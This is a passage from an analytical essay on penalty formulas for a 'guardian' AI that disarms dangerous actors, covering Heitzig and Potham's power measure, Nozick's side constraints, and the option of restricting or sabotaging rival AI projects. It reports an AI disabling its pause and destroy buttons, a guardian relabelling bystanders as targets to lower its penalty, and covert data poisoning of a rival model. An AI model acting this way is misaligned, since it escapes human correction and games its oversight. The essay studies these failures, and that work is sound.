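Because the logarithm is base 2, the unit is the bit. Someone who can reach any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, so a choice between two goals is 1 bit, a choice among sixteen is 4 bits, and a person with only one possible future has 0.

The exponent $\zeta$ rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham recommend setting it to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. The measure also allows for human limits, unlike the information-theoretic measure of empowerment. If the AI offered somebody a thousand buttons, they would often press the wrong one, and their measured power would fall.

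The next step combines everyone's power into a single figure,

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the objective favours people with little power. It is easiest to read from the inside. With $\xi = 1$, each person adds a shortfall to the sum: 1 if they have no choice at all, 0.5 if they have 1 bit, 0.25 if they have 2, and so on. The AI tries to keep the total shortfall low.

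Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of conditions for the measure. Two of them rule out the designer's earlier ways of singling out X. Neutrality requires a person's power to depend only on how attainable their goals are, not on what the goals are, so the weapon counts the same as the vaccine. Under anonymity, the total depends only on how much power people have, whoever they are, so X counts the same as a nurse.

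Another condition is that $P$ must rise with every individual's power, so disarming X always counts as a loss in itself. The guardian can justify it only by what other people gain. Two more conditions determine how those gains and losses compare. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise $P$, as long as it does not reverse their positions. Some losses to one person must also be so severe that no gain to an equally powerful person could make up for them.

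### Disarming X under the power formula

X is one person here, because the formula measures people, and has 4 bits of power. Four bystanders have 3 bits each, and X's attack would reduce them to 1 bit each. The guardian can either take targeted action, which leaves X with 2 bits, or remove all of X's choices. Either plan prevents the attack. With $\xi = 1$, the results are as follows.

| | X's power | Each bystander's power | $P$, four bystanders | $P$, one bystander |
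|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, and X attacks | 4 | 1 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Targeted disarmament | 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| Total disempowerment of X | 0 | 3 | −0.58 | −0.17 |

Targeted disarmament is the best plan in both cases, although nobody told the guardian that X or the weapon was dangerous. Reducing X from 4 bits to 2 adds 0.1875 to the total shortfall, and removing the remaining 2 bits adds another 0.75. The formula therefore leads the guardian to look for the gentlest plan that works, which philosophers of self-defence call the necessity condition.

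Totally disempowering X is worse than letting it attack one or two bystanders, but better than letting it attack three or more. A simple count of goals would not produce this result as easily, because it gives X's last goal the same weight as any other.

These figures assume that the attack is certain. For uncertain threats, Heitzig and Potham add up power over time and across possible futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

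The discount factor $\gamma_r$ sets how much the future matters, $\eta$ makes the AI avoid periods of low power, and $\rho$ makes it avoid uncertainty. Suppose the guardian considers only one moment, after X would have attacked, and both $\eta$ and $\rho$ are 1. The guardian then compares plans by their average shortfall.

With four bystanders, doing nothing leaves a shortfall of 0.5625 if X does not attack and 2.0625 if it does. Targeted disarmament leaves a shortfall of 0.75 either way, so the guardian should disarm X when $p$, the probability that X attacks, is above 0.125. Total disempowerment leaves a shortfall of 1.5, so if it is the only alternative to doing nothing, the guardian should choose it only when $p$ is above 0.625. With one bystander, the threshold for targeted disarmament rises to 0.5, and total disempowerment is never worth it.

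The guardian would not always choose the best plan, because Heitzig and Potham want their AI to maximise $L$ only softly. It picks each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term power the action leads to and $\beta$ is a number the designer sets. They sensibly reason that the formula surely misses some aspects of power, and that an AI that maximised it fully might sacrifice those. But with four bystanders, an attack that is certain and $\beta = 5$, the guardian would strip X of everything about 3% of the time. A designer would have to remove plans like that before the guardian chose.

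### Protecting a person's last choice

An earlier version of the objective already had a large penalty for taking X's last options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets $\xi = 1$ so that the AI has no incentive to take away a person's last binary choice. Taking someone from 1 bit to 0 adds 0.5 to the shortfall. Another person who already has 1 bit or more contributes at most 0.5, so even giving that person unlimited power could not outweigh the loss.

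That protects one person against one other. The 2026 version gives the general rule that if $k$ is at most $2^{\xi}-1$, raising $k$ people from 1 bit to any amount of power cannot make up for taking one person from 1 bit to 0. With $\xi = 1$, gains to two people can outweigh that loss. Protecting X's last choice against gains to a town of a thousand would require $\xi$ to be about 10, and against gains to everyone on Earth, about 33.

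A guardian with a high $\xi$ could still act against a massacre, because the rule covers bystanders who would otherwise still have 1 bit, and someone whom X kills has none. With $\xi = 10$, the guardian would refuse to strip X of everything to widen a thousand people's choices from two goals to eight, but it would do so to save two lives. Most people would probably accept both decisions.

They might not accept the formula's result when there is only one victim. Suppose X has 4 bits, will kill one person who has 3, and can be stopped only by total disempowerment. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ is −0.09 if the guardian lets the killing happen and −0.17 if it stops X, so under the formula the guardian should do nothing. Anonymity means that only the amounts matter (4 bits and none if X kills, 3 bits and none if X is stopped), regardless of which person is the killer. Giving X a lower weight, as McMahan's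 account of liability supports, would fix this, but anonymity rules it out.

### Taking power from harmless people

The extra weight the formula gives to the weak has a drawback even when nobody is a threat. Suppose one harmless person has 6 bits and another has 1. If an AI changes this to 4 bits and 2, $P$ rises from 0.96 to 1.68. The first person goes from 64 goals to 16, and the second from 2 to 4. The AI therefore counts it as a clear improvement to remove 48 options and create 2.

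The AI would even cut the first person from 64 goals to 4 if that were necessary to bring the second up to 4, since $P$ would still rise. Raising $\xi$ to protect X better makes this worse. At $\xi = 10$, the AI would leave the first person with 3 goals to raise the second from 2 to 4. The trade is less extreme between people who start out equal. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the AI would take one of many options from someone only if this gave at least two new options to someone equally well off, or five to someone with twice as many.

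Both papers acknowledge that the AI may redistribute power between people. Heitzig and Potham note that it does so only when this raises total human power as they measure it, and say it is unclear whether that is undesirable. It may well be desirable in an AI that divides up a budget, but it is close to disqualifying in a guardian, because a mandate to prevent catastrophes would become a mandate to level everyone's abilities. The guardian would target a large hospital or a successful company simply because it was strong.

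A designer can keep the useful part by limiting when the formula applies. Before considering $P$, the guardian could check that one actor is about to take options from another, and that the plan restricts only that actor. But this check requires deciding who is dangerous, which netting was supposed to avoid. The plain count of goals handles this particular case better, since it would immediately reject a trade of 48 options for 2.

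Credit for helping people also affects whether they can switch the AI off. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can disable either its pause button or its destroy button. In one of their simulations, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it. It leaves the pause button working only if the person's chance of pressing it at each step is below about one in eleven. As with the net penalty, the operators' control over a guardian would have to come from a separate rule.

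### When one person's power threatens another's

Heitzig and Potham did not investigate how one person's abilities affect another person's power, which is the part a guardian needs most. They list it as future work. They expect, without a formal analysis, that their AI would be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality. That does not establish whether it would take such means away from someone who already had them.

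A serious obstacle here is that the AI does not guess at other people's actual goals. When it estimates what a bystander can achieve, it averages over everything that other people might want. If the AI gives each of X's three possible goals in the laboratory example the same chance, and X attacks whenever it wants the weapon, then $p$ is one third no matter what X is planning. That is below 0.4, so a guardian that used this estimate with the net penalty would leave the synthesiser alone even if X had announced the attack. The guardian would also treat a harmless laboratory with the same equipment as being as dangerous as X.

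Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the AI gradually learns what people want and replaces the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by each goal's likelihood. This would let the guardian recognise an announced attack. But if the guardian also uses these weights to measure X's own power, the weapon becomes the most valuable thing X has, and taking it away counts as a severe loss. The guardian should use what it learns about X's intentions to forecast the attack, but not to measure what X loses.

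They also mention that the measure depends on how finely the designer divides up the possible goals, which is the same problem as with the ten pathogens. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. That removes one opportunity for manipulation, but the division into states can still be finer in some places than in others.

So far, experiments have tested only the helpful side of the objective. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained an AI in a small grid world with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, opened the door and then moved out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Because there was only one human, the AI had nobody to disarm and did not have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

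### Coercion for the sake of freedom

The idea that taking freedom from one person can serve freedom is an old one. *Immanuel Kant's Theory of Justice* quotes the passage in which Kant justifies legal coercion. Kant says that coercion hinders freedom, but if someone uses their freedom in a way that hinders the freedom of others under universal laws, coercion that counteracts this is consistent with everyone's freedom and is just. He concludes that having a right includes authorization to coerce anyone who violates it.

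Kant's argument seems to permit a guardian to disarm X, since X's attack would hinder the freedom of the hospital and the town, and removing the synthesiser would hinder the attack. Unlike the net penalty, however, the argument does not add up gains and losses. The coercion is just because it counteracts a wrong, and it would still be just if X had a hundred members and only one victim. Nor does the argument permit the guardian to take the hospital's diagnostics, however many people in the town would benefit, because the hospital has wronged nobody.

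The American political philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the summing version as a "utilitarianism of rights". It minimizes violations of rights, where ordinary utilitarianism maximizes happiness, so it requires violating one person's rights whenever that prevents enough violations by others. Nozick's example is a mob that is burning and killing its way through part of a town. Someone could calm it by punishing a man they know to be innocent. If the man loses three goals and the mob would have destroyed thirty, the net penalty for punishing him is −27.

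Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. He bases this on the Kantian principle that people are ends and may not be used as mere means without their consent. He also considers whether one could imitate a side constraint by giving infinite weight to one's own violations, so that no number of violations by others could outweigh them. He regards this as a trick, but refers the reader to a mathematics book for a way to turn constraints into penalty functions. A guardian's designer would have to do roughly the same thing.

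In the laboratory example, a side constraint would limit what the guardian may take from the hospital and the town, however much it saves. The designer should measure that limit against a forecast in which X does not attack. Under the usual inaction baseline, taking a bystander goal that X will probably destroy counts as almost no loss, but Nozick holds that nobody may wrong a person just because someone else is about to. Against the no-attack forecast, the bystanders lose nothing when the guardian removes the synthesiser, one goal when it seizes the laboratory and four when it cuts the grid, at every value of $p$. Any limit below one goal permits only removing the synthesiser.

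The obvious objection to a strict limit is that it would make the guardian stand by while a pathogen killed millions, if the only way to stop it were to close one hospital's laboratory for a day. Nozick asked whether side constraints are absolute or may give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but said he hoped largely to avoid the question. A guardian's designer can't avoid it, because a guardian exists to prevent exactly such catastrophes. The designer can allow an exception, but must then specify how large a catastrophe has to be to qualify, and the net penalty is a reasonable way to measure that.

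### Restricting many people to stop one

Netting becomes most dangerous when the guardian doesn't know who the attacker is. Suppose one of a hundred chemists, each equally likely to be the one, is certainly making a weapon that would put 500 of a city's goals out of reach. Closing a chemist's laboratory removes two goals. Closing all hundred removes 200 and saves 500, for a net penalty of −300, so the guardian closes them all, including those of the 99 chemists who have done nothing.

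Closing half of them would be worse by this measure, at −150. Each chemist individually has a 1% chance of being the attacker, which is above the break-even probability of 2 in 500, or 0.4%. That break-even probability falls as the city grows. With enough people at risk, the guardian would restrict anyone who could conceivably do harm, which for a cheap and deadly technology might be most people with a scientific education.

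The power formula does not prevent this at $\xi = 1$. Suppose an attack by X would reduce each of a thousand bystanders from 3 bits to 1, and the only plan available is to disempower X completely. Under the formula, the guardian should do so whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.25%. A higher $\xi$ would prevent this, but it would also increase the pressure to take power from people who are strong but harmless.

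Courts have faced a human version of the same problem. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court decided that detaining dangerous people is regulation, not punishment. Punishment requires guilt, but regulation allows a court to weigh the community's safety against one person's liberty, much as a net penalty does. The legal scholar Michael Louis Corrado argues that the person's freedom is an obstacle to any simple right to detain. He admits that the argument is complex and not conclusive, and he looks for a middle ground.

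The net penalty includes that freedom only as a number. If a chemist has a 1% chance of attacking, the 99% chance of never attacking lowers the expected benefit of closing the laboratory, but it gives the chemist no further claim to be left alone. A designer who thinks innocent people have such a claim could add a rule that the guardian may not take a goal from anyone whose chance of attacking is below, say, 50%, whatever the total. Under that rule, the guardian would leave all hundred chemists alone, and the city would lose its 500 goals.

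Often there is a better plan than either. Suppose the guardian can inspect every laboratory, and each inspection lowers the chemist's chance of reaching one goal by 0.1. Inspecting all hundred laboratories adds 10 to the penalty, and closing the one guilty laboratory adds 2, so the net penalty is −488. Even without a floor, the guardian would choose this over closing every laboratory. A strict floor would forbid the inspections too, so the floor should apply only when a chemist loses a whole goal. If inspection can't identify the attacker, the designer has to decide how many innocent chemists the guardian may shut down to stop one guilty one.

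## When the target is a rival AI project

X's synthesiser matters to few people outside its laboratory. But a rival AI project, meaning a company or government training an AI able to cause a catastrophe, depends on chips, trained models and skilled staff. All three are useful for almost any goal that involves a computer. Disarming the project therefore takes away many harmless uses along with the dangerous one, mostly from people who have never heard of the project.

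Suppose X's laboratory contains a cluster of AI chips instead of a synthesiser, and X is using the cluster to train an AI that would escape control with probability $p$. X also needs the cluster to make its vaccine. The town's work and trade depend on an older model that X runs on the same chips, and the hospital runs its diagnostics on a few chips of its own. Teaching, emergency care and travel need no chips. If the new AI escapes, the other seven goals can't be achieved, including X's vaccine and teaching, because X would be as helpless against the AI as everyone else.

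| Plan | Goals lost | Losses-only penalty | Net penalty | Break-even $p$, dangerous AI counted | Break-even $p$, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the size of training runs | dangerous AI | $1$ | $1-7p$ | 0.14 | 0 |
| Wreck X's cluster | dangerous AI, vaccine, work, trade | $4-3p$ | $4-7p$ | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Destroy all AI chips | the same four, and diagnostics | $5-4p$ | $5-7p$ | 0.71 | 0.57 |

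Taking the synthesiser removed two goals, and wrecking the cluster removes four. Both penalties in the table still rank the plans correctly. The two-sided penalty fails again, because it is lowest for destroying every chip when $p > 0.5$.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. At $p = 0.1$, a net penalty would permit only the cap, and only if the designer has left the dangerous AI off the list. But that result depends on a short list of seven goals, four of which need chips. If each person had twenty goals and lost only one without chips, destroying all chips would break even at 5%. Extinction threatens every goal of every person, so a net penalty will permit almost any plan that leaves people alive, and bystanders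 depend on there being a gentler plan that works.

### Destroying every chip or sabotaging one project

Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs", which he offers as a mild overestimate and doesn't advocate, is the bluntest plan and would take something from everyone who uses an advanced chip. But it would delay dangerous AI projects. Scher and colleagues think that if the world decommissioned its chips and the industry that makes them, a country that wanted to build a dangerous AI might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would make it much easier for others to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using existing models safely.

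Sabotage affects fewer people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state bidding for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The theory is about deterrence between states, but a guardian could escalate through the same measures, with bystanders losing more at each step.

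Spying on a project invades its staff's privacy. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data so the finished model performs poorly, does little to anyone outside the project unless the developer fails to notice and sells the flawed model to, for example, a hospital. An open cyberattack may disable a data centre's cooling, which stops every service that runs there. It may also hit a nearby power plant, which is close to cutting the grid in the original example. The next steps in escalation are missiles and then threats to things unrelated to AI.

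To spare bystanders, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks one that merely runs consumer services. Remote siting protects people who would otherwise live nearby, but not those who depend on the data centre's services. Scher and colleagues decided against asking for remote siting, partly because they think a data centre can probably be shut down without much collateral damage. Inspection is more useful to a guardian, but it only helps if the dangerous training and the consumer services are in different places, and in the example above they share a cluster.

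The gentler steps may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic strikes alone. A guardian would face the same problem, because the better a rival defends its computers, the more the lowest-penalty plan that still works would harm everybody nearby.

### A treaty that caps training

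Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence. It limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, they use. The draft bans any run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and bans using more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to further train an existing model. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs need no permission.

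It also requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. Running at full capacity, they would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so a hobbyist could train a small model freely, but secretly crossing the banned threshold would be impractical.

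The draft tries to spare bystanders in other ways. Owners keep their chips, and if inspectors move a small cluster into a larger data centre, its owner can still use it remotely, as cloud customers do. The coalition's technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. An exempted run may even exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP under supervision.

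The exemptions resemble the permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft shifts the burden of proof by stating that unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors therefore don't have to work out what a developer intends, which was the difficulty with Iran's uranium. However, some harmless projects will count as dangerous because nobody approved them in time.

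Several groups would still lose a good deal. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that could make dangerous AI cheaper to train, and they estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to new AI chips. Everyone would lose the benefits that larger models might have brought. Operators would have to switch off any set of chips if inspectors couldn't establish what it was doing, so users could lose as much from a failure of monitoring as from sabotage.

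Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary moratorium. They argue that militaries want exactly the capabilities it would forbid, and that states would break it without verification and the threat of force. Scher and colleagues provide for both, with enforcement that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project. The cap therefore places little burden on bystanders only as long as nearly everyone complies. A guardian that helped enforce it would need to calculate the penalty separately for each violator, and its possible plans would again include sabotage.

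### Restricting access to a particular model

If the danger comes from a model's customers rather than its developer, the developer can limit who gets which answers. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September, when Mythos was open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

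A guardian's designer chooses which options to protect and whose. Limiting the strongest model to vetted users involves both choices. A vetted hospital keeps the option of using it to search its own software for flaws, while an anonymous user loses that option.

Anthropic says its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that they sometimes catch harmless requests because it set them cautiously. General users who are affected would usually still get an answer, though a less capable one. Defenders without vetted access could lose more. TechSpot reports that about 150 organisations received an earlier preview of Mythos from April, and that users found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. A small water company outside the programme would have similar flaws but wouldn't have Mythos to help find them.

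| Intervention | Bystanders affected | Options they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying all advanced chips | Every owner and user of the chips | Running any model, and other work that needs the chips |
| Sabotaging one project | Its staff and customers, and neighbours if the attack hits a power plant | Services from the same data centre, and possibly electricity |
| Capping training by treaty | Owners of clusters above 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025), thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, non-member countries | Unmonitored computing, some research, future larger models |
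| Restricting access to one model | Users in under 5% of sessions, and defenders without vetted access | The strongest answers on a few subjects |

Access limits carry by far the smallest penalty, but they don't disarm a rival project. Anthropic can apply them because it runs the model itself and can check each request. X would control its own model in the same way, and would be unlikely to limit its own access.

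### Removing one capability from a model

Everyone would be better off if a developer could remove a model's dangerous ability and leave the rest. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills.

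Moonshot tested the effect on in-house tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

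Removing the hacking material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the cuts, K3.1 Pro gained 57.2 points over K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from general programming skill, since someone who can find and fix a fault in a large program has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so it would also have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

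K3 was not an especially strong hacker. NIST, the US standards agency, published results from tests by British and American government institutes in which K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The best American models reached step 28.5. A developer can apparently turn a model that is mediocre at hacking into a good hacker without teaching it to hack.

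The released model seems to have kept more of its harmless abilities. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. So the cuts were quite well targeted but weak, and a guardian that needed to remove X's hacking ability would have to remove much more of its ordinary programming ability too.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release a model that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, and by its own figures the cuts brought K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to just below it. That is a sensible aim for one company, but the result is hard to count as disarmament. Attackers can download DeepSeek's stronger model instead, so in terms of goal-agent pairs the cuts took almost nothing from them. Defenders can do the same, so they also lost little. ChinaTechNews reports Moonshot's view that open models help more organisations check their own software, including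 old systems that get little attention. If every developer made the same cuts, attackers and defenders would both lose more.

### Models that anyone can download

Both Kimi models are open-weight, meaning that Moonshot publishes the numbers, or weights, that make up the trained model. Anybody can run or modify them on their own machines, and nobody can recall a copy. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking ability of such models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

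A guardian's plan against the developer of a dangerous model might be enough before release, while only that developer holds the model. After release, the model is on any number of computers, most of which belong to people with harmless uses for it.

A November 2026 investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures for two of them. At Airbnb, Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a customised Alibaba model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. It estimates that replacing one of them, which is part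 of a larger system, could take six months.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that if the models became entrenched, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees worry about dependence on China and about security flaws, not about an AI that escapes control, but their evidence shows who would lose if a guardian or a government tried to remove a popular model.

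The investigation also found that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with the developers and had paid them nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of it. A penalty on lost options can only count the people on its list, and the developer of an open model can't list all its users. The guardian would underestimate the damage, perhaps by a lot, unless it added an allowance for users it can't see.

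Nobody can withdraw the weights, so control has to apply to the chips that run them. Scher and colleagues accept this for models that already exist and would let people keep using them. They counted between 50 and 100 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP in mid-2025, and there must be more now. The ban on further training above $10^{23}$ FLOP would stop only large modifications, not smaller ones. Sixteen H100s could run for a week at a time below the monitored threshold, which may be long enough to restore some of what a developer like Moonshot had left out.

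Hardware controls may still work for the very largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1,500 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on sixteen H100s. Anyone running the model entirely on such chips would need a cluster big enough to fall under the draft agreement. But the agreement would also cover companies such as Airbnb, and it would not cover smaller models.

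If simply running a released model could cause a catastrophe, monitoring its training would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues say that governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that needs sixteen H100s today would need only one in about two and a half years, and consumer computers would later be powerful enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

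All this gives a guardian a reason to act before a release, when the penalty is still small, although it will then have weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. Its forecast of what happens if it does nothing has to extend past the release date. Otherwise, waiting will seem to add no penalty, even though the guardian would then have to act against everyone who has a copy instead of one developer.

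### Whether the rival AI's own options count

So far the list of goal-agent pairs has included only people and their organisations. Heitzig and Potham count only humans in their measure of power. A designer who thinks an AI might have interests of its own could add it as another agent, which would have a large effect on the penalty.

Suppose X's AI is finished and can reach a hundred goals. Shutting it down would add 100 to the penalty and save at most seven goals for X, the hospital and the town, so a guardian with a net penalty would never do it. A more capable AI can reach more goals, so the guardian would be less willing to shut it down, although stopping it matters more.

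The power formula would limit this, if one extended it to AI systems. An AI with 20 bits of power contributes almost nothing to the total shortfall, and removing all of its power adds just under 1, about the same as for a person. But software is easy to copy, and Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. The formula doesn't specify whether to count the copies as separate agents or as one. If each copy counts as an agent, shutting them all down adds about 10,000 to the shortfall. Killing a person with 3 bits adds 0.875, so the guardian would have to save more than 11,400 such people before the shutdown was worthwhile. If the copies count as one agent, saving two people is enough.

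Counting X's AI as an agent also makes timing matter more. The original list contains only goals that some agent can reach at the outset, so an AI that X hasn't finished training adds nothing to it. Stopping the training run would therefore incur no penalty, but switching off X's AI a day after it was finished would incur a penalty of a hundred goals.

A designer who leaves AI systems' goals off the list avoids these results, and bystanders' AI systems still have some protection through their users. If a guardian disables the model behind Airbnb's assistant, guests and hosts lose its help, and that loss already counts because their goals are on the list. Adding the assistant's goal of answering them would count the same loss twice. Only goals that an AI has for its own sake would add anything, and it is far from settled whether any present system has such goals in a sense that matters morally.

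If the penalty leaves out AI systems and some of them do have interests, a guardian could delete millions of them without any penalty. As a precaution, when two plans are equally bad for people, the guardian can choose the one that takes less from the AI, for example by pausing it and keeping a sealed copy of its weights instead of erasing them. The designer should drop this precaution where someone might steal the copy, because keeping it would then be worse for people. AI systems' gains should never offset human losses. Under a net penalty that allowed this, the guardian could make up for blacking out the town by giving another AI, or itself, a few more options.

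## Wrongly named targets and actors who exploit the rule

Any penalty that treats targets differently from bystanders depends on the guardian telling them apart. Dangerous laboratories are presumably rare, so even a good test can flag more harmless laboratories than dangerous ones.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories own a synthesiser, 10 of them are planning an attack, and the guardian has a test that gives the right answer 95% of the time. On average, the test flags 9.5 of the dangerous laboratories and 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones. If the guardian disarms all 59, then 84% of the laboratories it disarms are harmless. To reduce that share to 50%, the test would have to clear about 99% of the harmless laboratories.

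The innocent laboratories' losses depend on the weight the designer gives to targets' options. Suppose each laboratory can reach the same three goals as X (weapon, vaccine and teaching) and no bystander depends on any of them. At a weight of 0, the guardian has no reason to leave a laboratory anything, so it could seize all 59. The innocent laboratories would then lose their vaccine work and their teaching, a total of 99 harmless goals. At a weight of 0.25, the guardian removes only the synthesisers, and the innocent laboratories lose 49.5 harmless goals.

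A low positive weight can also keep the guardian from acting on a single test. Suppose the guardian earns a reward of 1.5 only if the laboratory it disarms was dangerous. A flagged laboratory has a 16% chance of being dangerous, so the expected reward is 0.24, less than the penalty of 0.5 for removing a synthesiser at a weight of 0.25. At a weight of 0 there is no penalty, so any expected reward is enough and the guardian disarms all 59 flagged laboratories.

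If the guardian adds a second test, independent of the first and equally accurate, about 9 dangerous and 2.5 harmless laboratories fail both. Each has a 78% chance of being dangerous, so the expected reward rises to 1.18 and the guardian acts. Waiting for the second test spares 47 innocent laboratories but misses about half a dangerous one on average, which could be a bad tradeoff if one attack would kill millions. With a reward of 15 instead of 1.5, the guardian would disarm all 59 after the first test, but it would still take only their synthesisers.

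These figures overstate how much the second test helps, because a vaccine laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens for good reasons will probably look suspicious on both tests. The operators also have to check afterwards whether each laboratory was dangerous. If they instead give the guardian a reward of 1.5 for every flagged laboratory it disarms, it makes a net gain of 1.0 from each one, including the innocent ones.

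Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, soldiers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar rule covers places such as houses and schools. A guardian that followed this rule would treat all 59 laboratories as bystanders until it had better evidence.

### The guardian's reason to relabel

The errors above are honest mistakes. But if the guardian names the targets, and naming a target lowers the penalty, the guardian can make the penalty small for almost any action.

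Under a losses-only penalty with a weight of 0 on targets, and with only a 10% chance that X attacks, the plan to cut the power grid has a penalty of 3.6 because the blackout takes two goals from the hospital and two from the town. If the guardian labels the hospital a target too, the penalty falls to 1.8, and if it adds the town, the penalty is 0. A guardian that earns 1.5 for ending any threat would then black out the town. It wouldn't need to intend any deception, because training will favour labelling more agents as targets if doing so leads to higher scores.

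A positive weight on targets limits what the guardian can gain this way. With a weight of 0.25, the penalty for the blackout is 4.35 when only X is a target and 1.65 when everyone is, which is still more than the reward.

Military lawyers have a very similar debate about human shields, civilians whose presence is supposed to deter an attack on a military target. Bouchié de Belle (2008), in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts*, rejects the intuitive idea that civilians who volunteer as shields should count for less than those chained to the target, which she describes as applying a lower coefficient to one side of an equation. She objects partly because attackers would be tempted to classify every civilian near a target as a volunteer. She adds that a commander can seldom tell a volunteer from someone who gave in to pressure.

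Turner has suggested intent verification as a general check against such tricks. The agent incurs a prohibitive penalty for any step that doesn't make its own task easier than doing nothing would. Labelling the hospital a target does nothing to stop X, so the check would catch it, provided that labelling is a separate step. The check would miss a guardian whose estimate of the hospital's guilt drifted upwards.

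### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is a list of targets that the guardian can't edit. A court or a panel of officials decides who goes on it, and the guardian can only propose names. The guardian can then no longer gain simply by relabelling someone, but it probably still supplies most of the evidence and has a reason to favour evidence that adds names. The list also gives power to whoever keeps it, since they could add a political opponent as easily as a weapon maker. Getting a name approved is also slow, which is a problem when a weapon is nearly finished.

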